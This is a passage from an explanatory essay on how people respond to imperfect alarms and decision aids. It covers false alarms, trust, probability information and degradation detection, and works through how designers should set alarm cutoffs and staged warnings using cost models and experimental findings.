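In theory, false alarms should not affect how people respond to silence if silence remains just as trustworthy. Manzey and colleagues found no sign of such an effect, but other researchers did. Schuler describes an experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in which one aid gave many false alarms but never missed a failure. Its users became less willing to rely on its alarms and also on its silence, and they did worse on a tracking task than people with no aid.

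Wiczorek and Meyer found a similar effect in their 2016 experiment with blurry digits. Two of their systems were equally reliable when they indicated that the target was absent, but one gave more false alarms. When the researchers described the task as cancer screening, students using the system with more false alarms often looked again, whether it indicated that the target was present or absent. They may have judged the system as a whole instead of judging each kind of cue separately.

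### When people have their own evidence

An operator who can see the equipment has to combine the warning with their own judgement. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) gave 80 students a quality-control task in which they judged products by the length of bars on a screen. Half had an aid that was more accurate than they were on their own (90% correct), and half had one that was less accurate (70% correct).

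Students relied too little on the better aid. They trusted it about as much as they trusted themselves, even though it was more accurate than they were. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right made them rely on it more and improved their performance.

Students also made some use of the weaker aid, with or without feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer call this misuse, but a cue that is right 70% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If its errors are independent of the student's, it should still change the decision when the student is unsure. Using it is a mistake only if the student gives it too much weight.

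Students who trusted the aid more also relied on it more. The same was true in the chemical plant, although response rates there were less strongly linked to trust than to estimates of the PPV. Students' confidence in their own judgement made no measurable difference to their reliance, which counts against the idea that people follow an aid only when they trust it more than themselves.

### Telling people the probability

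If misjudged probabilities were the main problem, giving operators the right figures should solve it, but it matters which figures they get. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, gave 60 participants in the drone task one of three kinds of information: how often the aid was right overall, how often it was right when it gave an alarm and when it stayed silent, or its hit rate and correct-rejection rate (the share of normal situations in which it stays silent).

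In Du and colleagues' experiment, people who knew only the hit and correct-rejection rates used the aid less appropriately and scored lower than the others. To find the chance that a warning was true, they would have had to apply Bayes' rule themselves. The experiment had no uninformed group, so it doesn't show how much any of the three kinds of information it compared helps relative to none. Schuler's later experiment did include such a group, and people who received these kinds of figures adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than that group.

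Experts have trouble with the calculation too. Schuler cites a study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which 48 physicians estimated the chance of disease after a positive test. They got it right in 10% of cases when the information came as probabilities, and in 46% when it came as counts of patients.

Telling people the probability on each occasion can help more than telling them the average for all warnings, because they can then treat warnings differently. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads with advice from a decision aid. Slightly reducing the aid's false alarms did not significantly change compliance or decision quality, but adding the probability of freezing improved both.

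People can make poor decisions even when they have good information. Some students in the first plant experiment mixed their responses when the PPV was far below the threshold, even though they had seen the alarm's exact record.

### Noticing that an aid has got worse

An operator who knows the PPV today may not know it next year, because sensors wear out and conditions change. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) examines how large an unannounced decline in reliability must be for people to notice it. It reanalyses an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which 60 participants reported when they thought an aid had deteriorated. The aid's reliability started at 75% or 90%, then either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points.

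The study measured the loss at which half of participants would have reported a decline. This loss shrank the longer people watched, up to the limit of 100 trials. In the later trials it was larger for the aid that began at 90%, which suggests that a good record makes people slower to suspect a problem.

Part of this difference may come from false suspicion. An aid that is wrong a quarter of the time gives people more reasons to report a decline when there is none, and people did report declines more often at 75% when the loss was small. At 90%, their reports rose more steeply with the size of the loss, which suggests that they were better at telling real declines from chance.

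Small declines in an aid's reliability are hard to detect quickly. An aid that is 90% reliable makes about 10 errors in 100 trials, and one that is 85% reliable makes about 15. But the count of 10 commonly varies by 3 in either direction by chance, so even someone who counted every error would often be unsure whether reliability had fallen.

### Rare failures outside the laboratory

These experiments mostly tested students, who could respond to an alarm with a click or two and lost only points if they were wrong. Manzey and colleagues warn that the ease of responding may have exaggerated compliance with good alarms. They also note that real misses are often much worse than false alarms, so penalizing both equally may have encouraged people to ignore alarms. They recommend requiring operators of dangerous equipment to respond to alarms they can't check, as airline pilots already must with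 collision warnings.

Evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed. In one experiment reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watching road scenes ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. Some earlier driving studies found that people complied less as false alarms increased, while others found little difference.

People may also forgive a false alarm when they understand the danger. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* points out that observers later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano in the Caribbean to be justified, although no major eruption followed. The failure to warn people before the eruptions of Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 brought lasting criticism. These are only a few cases, and the response to one evacuation is weak evidence of how people would respond to repeated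 evacuations.

The greatest difference from the laboratory is that real operators learn more slowly. Even at the lowest base rate in the plant experiments, participants saw about four true alarms and 38 false ones in 13 minutes. With three shifts a day and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the pump's alarm sounds about 24 times a year, and about two of those alarms are true. An operator who works a third of the shifts hears eight warnings a year and has a 50% chance of hearing no true warning in the first year.

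That operator might reasonably start to doubt the alarm, even though stopping the pump is still the right response to every warning. Records from many operators and similar pumps would give a much better estimate of the PPV than one person's memory.

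## Where a designer should set the alarm

The designer chooses which sensor readings trigger the alarm, and therefore how many failures it misses and how many false alarms the operator hears. In earlier examples, the pump's false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 2% while its hit rate stayed at 90%, which would require a better sensor. With the existing sensor, raising the cutoff lowers both the false-alarm rate and the hit rate.

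### The best cutoff if operators obey every alarm

Suppose vibration readings from normal pumps follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and readings from failing pumps follow the same curve centred on 2.93. A cutoff of 1.64 then gives the original alarm's hit rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 5%.

Each reading has its own likelihood ratio, which is the height of the failing pumps' curve at that reading divided by the height of the normal pumps' curve. If the operator will stop the pump at every alarm, the alarm should sound only for readings that justify a stop. The required ratio is the one derived earlier for a warning, now applied to a single reading:

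sound the alarm if the likelihood ratio of the reading > threshold odds / prior odds

Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, give the same rule in terms of the values of the four outcomes. For the pump, the required ratio is again about 26.3, and the reading with that likelihood ratio is 2.58. The table shows what happens at different cutoffs if the operator always obeys:

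| Cutoff | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a reading at the cutoff | Average likelihood ratio of all alarms | PPV | Cost per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 90% | 5% | 1.7 | 18 | 3.5% | 0.56 |
| 2.05 | 81% | 2% | 5.6 | 40 | 7.5% | 0.29 |
| 2.33 | 73% | 1% | 12.5 | 73 | 13% | 0.22 |
| 2.58 | 64% | 0.5% | 26 | 129 | 20% | 0.21 |
| 3.09 | 43% | 0.1% | 117 | 435 | 47% | 0.24 |

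With no alarm, the cost is 0.40 units per shift. Obeying the original alarm costs more. The best cutoff reduces the cost by almost half, although it misses more than a third of failures.

An operator who hears only a tone can use the average likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, to work out how likely a failure is. The designer can use the likelihood ratio at the cutoff to check whether the weakest readings that set off the alarm are worth a stop. A reading exactly at the best cutoff, 2.58, means a 5% chance of failure, but the PPV is 20% because most alarms come from higher readings.

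A designer who confused the two might lower the cutoff until the PPV was 5%, thinking that alarms would then be just worth obeying. The PPV reaches 5% at a cutoff of about 1.84, where the cost per shift is 0.40, the same as with no alarm. Stopping for strong readings would still save money, but needless stops for weak ones would cost as much as that saved.

*Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses* (Nadler, Young and Fisher) compares three cutoffs for a system that warns bus drivers of pedestrians. Its figures are illustrative. In 100 miles, a bus meets 10 real threats and 100 harmless situations. The chance of hitting a pedestrian is 0.1% after a correct warning, 10% after a miss and 1% after a false alarm, and each collision costs $2 million.

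| Cutoff | Misses | False alarms | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 2 | $456,000 |
| Middle | 1 | 3 | $278,000 |
| Low | 0.1 | 20 | $439,800 |

The low cutoff eliminates nearly all misses but costs almost as much as the high one, because it gives 20 false alarms instead of 2.

Designers rarely know the exact shape of the two curves. They can instead try different cutoffs on past records and keep the cheapest, as Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues (2019) do in *Fire Now, Fire Later*. They studied alarms in business processes, such as a warning to the Dutch benefits agency that a client is probably receiving money they are no longer entitled to. Their cost model includes the costs of stepping in and of the bad outcome, compensation for stepping in needlessly, and the share of the damage that stepping in still prevents. Costs were lower when the cutoff could change as a case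 progressed. They were also lower when the system could delay an alarm instead of raising it as soon as the estimated risk crossed the cutoff, since some estimates jump up briefly and fall back.

### When operators ignore some alarms

Nadler and colleagues assume in their calculation that drivers respond the same way whatever the mix of true and false alarms, but they expect this assumption to be wrong in practice. If false alarms make people less willing to respond, lowering the cutoff also makes every true alarm less useful.

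Roulston and Smith model this for weather warnings. A forecaster issues a warning when the probability of bad weather exceeds a cutoff w. A fraction q of users comply and pay C for protection, and the rest risk the loss L. If forecasts of every probability from 0 to 100% are equally common and the forecasts are well calibrated, the average cost as a share of L is:

1/2 + qc(1 − w) − q(1 − w²)/2

Here c is the cost-loss ratio C/L. The first term, 1/2, is the cost if nobody takes protective action, the second is the cost of protection, and the third is the loss that protection avoids. If q is the same for every cutoff, the cost is lowest when w equals c, which is the ordinary cost-loss rule.

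In the simplest version of the model, q equals w, so a forecaster who warns at 5% gets 5% compliance and one who warns at 60% gets 60%. Substituting w for q and setting the slope of the cost to zero gives:

3w² − 4cw + 2c − 1 = 0

w = [2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)] / 3

For a cost-loss ratio of 5%, like the pump's, the best cutoff is 58%. If everyone complied, warning at 5% would cost 4.9% of L on average. With this model's compliance, it costs 47.7%, barely less than the 50% cost of giving no warnings. Warning at 58% costs 32%.

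This version assumes very impatient users. With a 5% cutoff, slightly more than half of the warnings are true, yet only one user in 20 responds. Roulston and Smith also let compliance, q, equal the cutoff, w, raised to a power, with smaller powers for more tolerant users. At a power of 0.2, compliance is 40% when the cutoff is 1% and 79% when it is 30%. The best cutoff for users with a cost-loss ratio of 1% is then about 30%, which costs them less than half as much as a 1% cutoff.

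The benefit is much smaller when confident forecasts are rare. At the time, Britain's Met Office issued early warnings of severe weather at a probability of 60%, which looks too high for events that do so much damage. Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance might justify it. But in their model, when severe weather is rare, a cutoff that high suits only users who are very intolerant of false alarms, and it reduces costs by less than 5%. They acknowledge that researchers know little about how compliance depends on the cutoff. People may copy their neighbours or react to the last few false alarms, in which case the best cutoff would change over time.

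The result is similar for the pump. Suppose the operator matches responses to the PPV, stopping the pump after 20% of alarms when 20% of alarms are true. With the cutoff at 2.58, the cost per shift rises from 0.21 to 0.36. The best cutoff for this operator is about 3.3, where the alarm sounds only if the reading indicates at least a 30% chance of failure. The alarm then catches only 36% of failures, but 59% of alarms are true, and the cost falls to 0.32.

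Raising the cutoff therefore recovers only about a quarter of the loss caused by operators responding to only some alarms. If the plant can persuade or require operators to stop at every alarm, it should do that and leave the cutoff at 2.58.

The kind of false alarm may matter as well as the number. Nadler and colleagues describe an experiment by Lees and Lee with two collision-warning systems. One gave warnings that drivers did not need but could understand, such as when a hazard appeared and then resolved itself. The other gave false alarms with no visible cause. Drivers trusted the first system more and slowed down more when a real collision threatened. A designer who treats both kinds as equally harmful may set the cutoff too high.

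### The operator and the alarm as one system

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, argue that designers should judge an alarm by how well it and the operator perform together. In their model, the alarm and the operator receive noisy, partly correlated signals. When the alarm sounds, the operator can examine the data and confirm or reject the warning. Sorkin and Woods show that the cutoff that gives the alarm the best hit and false-alarm rates on its own is not the best for the pair, and that designers can gain a lot by taking the operator's workload into account.

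In the pump example, the best cutoff depends on what the operator does after an alarm. Suppose the operator responds to every alarm with the perfect, instant check, which costs 1 unit. A false alarm then costs 1 unit instead of 10, so the alarm should sound whenever the probability of failure is above about 0.5%, the lower limit for checking. The best cutoff is then about 1.8. Even the original cutoff of 1.64, which is worse than no alarm if the operator always stops the pump, costs only about 0.11 units per shift with checks.

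The same sensor therefore has a best cutoff of about 1.8 for an operator who checks every alarm, 2.6 for one who obeys every alarm, and 3.3 for one who matches responses to the PPV. A busy operator may check alarms at first but ignore them as they become more frequent, so the designer needs to know how many alarms the operator has time to check.

*Do we really need more stages?*, an experiment with 60 students in the simulated chemical plant, supports the argument for a stricter cutoff. The students could not check the alarms. One group's alarm had a low cutoff and a PPV of 43%, and another's had a higher cutoff and a PPV of 69%. Students missed the fewest faults with the stricter alarm, although it was the most likely to miss a fault itself. They responded to it consistently, while most users of the other alarm responded only some of the time.

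However, a missed fault and a needless repair lost the same number of points, so the threshold for acting was 50%. With the low cutoff, alarms were true 43% of the time, so the best policy was to ignore them. A perfectly rational student would therefore also have missed more faults with that cutoff. The result shows that a designer can reduce misses by making alarms reliable enough to act on, but not that a stricter cutoff would be better in a plant where missed faults are far worse than needless repairs.

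Wickens and Colcombe found the opposite pattern in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. Student pilots kept a cursor on target, a stand-in for flying, while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. One group of 12 used an alert that made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 encounters. Another group of 12 used an alert with a lower cutoff, which made 4 misses and 16 false alarms.

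The pilots who received more false alarms were much better at telling conflicts from safe encounters. Their sensitivity, the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations, was 3.38, compared with 1.89 for the others. They also kept the cursor closer to its target, probably because they spent less time checking the traffic display while the alert was silent. In some conditions they responded about a second later, which may have improved their accuracy, since a conflict becomes clearer as the aircraft approach.

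Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement. Even their low-cutoff alert was correct about 70% of the time it sounded, and they warn against extending the result to systems with a PPV well below 50%. The findings contradict the idea that fewer false alarms are always better, but not Sorkin and Woods's argument that the cutoff should suit the operator.

A designer should not assume that people will combine an alarm with their own evidence efficiently. In the standard model, a person should require less evidence of their own to act after an alarm and more after silence. With the pump's original alarm, for example, the likelihood ratio of the person's own evidence must exceed 1.5 to justify a stop after a warning and about 250 to justify one during silence. Earlier experiments found that people adjust how much evidence they require in the right direction but not far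 enough.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared the results with seven models of how two judges might combine their opinions, including one in which the person tosses a coin whenever the two disagree. People's performance was closest to the two least efficient models and well below the best possible. A designer who chose a cutoff by assuming that the operator and aid combine their judgments ideally would therefore overestimate what the operator could add.

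### Choosing between a person and a machine

Sometimes the designer can leave the operator out and let the machine respond. Sheridan and Parasuraman propose choosing whichever has the lower expected cost. The comparison needs each one's miss and false-alarm rates, the base rate of failure, and the costs and benefits of correct and incorrect decisions. In the notation used here, automation is the better choice when:

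p × B × (human miss rate − machine miss rate) > (1 − p) × H × (machine false-alarm rate − human false-alarm rate)

The left side is what the plant gains from fewer missed failures, and the right side is what it loses from more needless stops.

Suppose an operator who watches the pump's gauges without an alarm misses 60% of failures and stops a healthy pump in 0.1% of shifts. An automatic shutdown with a cutoff of 2.58 misses 36% and stops a healthy pump in 0.5%. Catching more failures saves 0.002 × 190 × 0.24, or about 0.09 units per shift. The additional false stops cost 0.998 × 10 × 0.004, or about 0.04, so the plant should automate the shutdown. The total cost per shift is 0.21 units with the automatic shutdown and 0.26 with the operator.

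The result depends on the cutoff and the base rate. With the original cutoff of 1.64, the machine would cost 0.56 units per shift and the operator would be the better choice. If the pump failed less than about once in 1,100 shifts and the error rates of the machine and the operator stayed the same, the machine's extra false alarms would outweigh the failures it caught.

Sheridan and Parasuraman note that the same method can compare different forms of automation. For the pump, a mixed arrangement is best if the operator can check. The loss is about 0.11 units with an alarm followed by a perfect check, roughly half the loss with automatic shutdown. That advantage disappears if the operator is too busy to check or if most failures occur during the check.

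### Alarms with several stages

A single cutoff suits only one threshold probability. Suppose a second plant has the same pump and sensor, but a stop there costs 40 units, so its threshold is 20%. With the first plant's best cutoff, the PPV is only just above 20%, and stopping the pump at every alarm lowers the second plant's cost from 0.40 units per shift to 0.39.

A likelihood alarm divides warnings into stages according to how probable a failure is. If an amber light signals a 5% to 20% chance of failure and a red light signals a chance above 20%, about 10% of amber warnings and 48% of red ones are true. The first plant should stop the pump for either colour. The second should stop it only for red, which lowers its cost to 0.30. The designer can set these stages without knowing either plant's exact costs, as long as the operators know how often each colour's warnings are true.

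Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared alarms with two, three and four stages, counting the green light as a stage. Their 44 students used the simulated chemical plant without being able to check containers. All three systems had the same sensor and gave 68 warnings per 100 containers, of which 43% were true:

| System | Warning | Share true | Number of warnings | Average responses |
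|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Three-stage | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Four-stage | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with more stages. The response rates imply roughly 35 mistakes per 68 warnings with two stages, 22 with three and 18 with four. Most of the improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and the number of missed faults did not differ reliably.

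Both kinds of mistake lost 2 points, so the threshold for responding was about 50%. With three stages, the best policy was to respond to red and ignore yellow, which would have produced about 17 mistakes. Adding a fourth stage left this minimum about the same, because responding to the amber warnings and ignoring them were equally good. The extra stage seems to have helped by making the weakest warnings easier to ignore.

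Students may have treated the four-stage alarm as if it had two stages. In *Do we really need more stages?*, 10 of the 14 people with a four-stage alarm ignored nearly all of the weakest warnings, and half responded to nearly all of the amber ones. The binary alarm with the stricter cutoff led to better decisions than either staged alarm. This is a good reason to prefer a binary alarm when every user has the same payoffs and the designer knows them. It is weak evidence about users whose payoffs differ, because everyone in the experiment had the same ones.

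Stages can also help people decide what to check. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared two-stage and three-stage alarms with the same PPVs as in the table. Among the 30 of the 60 participants who could check containers, those with the two-stage alarm checked 92% of its warnings. Those with the three-stage alarm checked 92% of the weaker warnings, which were amber in this study, but only 37% of the red ones, and complied with the rest without checking. The two groups made about equally few mistakes, but the three-stage group used the time they saved to complete more chemical orders.

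Other experiments have found no benefit from graded alerts. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, by Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, made checking more demanding and found no advantage over binary alarms. Bartlett and McCarley's participants did about as well with binary cues as with graded ones. In Wickens and Colcombe's study, a three-level alert did not help pilots identify conflicts, and with the higher cutoff it made them slightly worse at keeping the cursor on target. Reading an extra level takes attention, and the pilots in that study could see the traffic themselves.

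These mixed results fit the threshold rule fairly well. A stage is useful only if it leads someone to act differently. If the probability of failure is far above every user's threshold at both amber and red, the operator should act on either warning, and the distinction only gives them more to think about.

### Letting users set the cutoff

A designer can also serve people with different costs by letting them adjust the alarm. Botzer and colleagues give the example of a children's intensive care unit, where normal heart rates depend on age, so a single cutoff would set off too many alarms for some patients. They also describe an earlier study by Lehto and colleagues in which people who set their own cutoffs did almost as well as people whose system chose the best one automatically, although about 30% of their adjustments went in the wrong direction.

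In their first experiment, Botzer and colleagues had 72 engineering students set the cutoff for a light that indicated whether a product was faulty. The chance of a fault was either 15% or 85%. In some batches students lost 120 points for a missed fault and 50 for a false alarm, and in others the losses were reversed. Students could change the cutoff after every 10 products. While choosing, one group saw how often the light would be right when it showed red and when it showed green, a second saw its hit and false-alarm rates, and a third saw neither.

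| Information shown | Average loss per product, first experiment | Average loss per product, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| How often each colour would be right | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| Hit and false-alarm rates | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Neither | 11.8 | 12.8 |

The second experiment, with 57 students, used different combinations of costs and fault rates. In both experiments, the group that saw how often each colour would be right did significantly better than a group that did not. The better-informed group also changed its cutoffs by about the right amount when the fault rate changed.

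No group adjusted enough for the costs. Reversing the losses should have changed the likelihood ratio at the cutoff by a factor of about 5.8, but students in the first experiment changed it by a factor of only about 1.6. Many said they aimed for about 95% on one of the percentages they saw and about 85% on the other. This strategy worked fairly well when the fault rate mattered more than the costs.

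Requiring nearly all alarms to be true could make an alarm nearly useless when failures are rare. If the pump's operator insisted that 95% of alarms be true, the cutoff would have to be so high that the alarm would catch only about 9% of failures. When the alarm stayed silent, there would still be no failure more than 99.8% of the time, so both percentages on the panel would look excellent despite the missed failures.

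A safer design would have users enter how many needless stops they would accept to prevent one failure, and calculate the cutoff from that number and the base rate. The tuberculosis research found that stated thresholds can be unreliable too, so the panel should also show how many failures the chosen cutoff would miss and how many false alarms it would give in a year.
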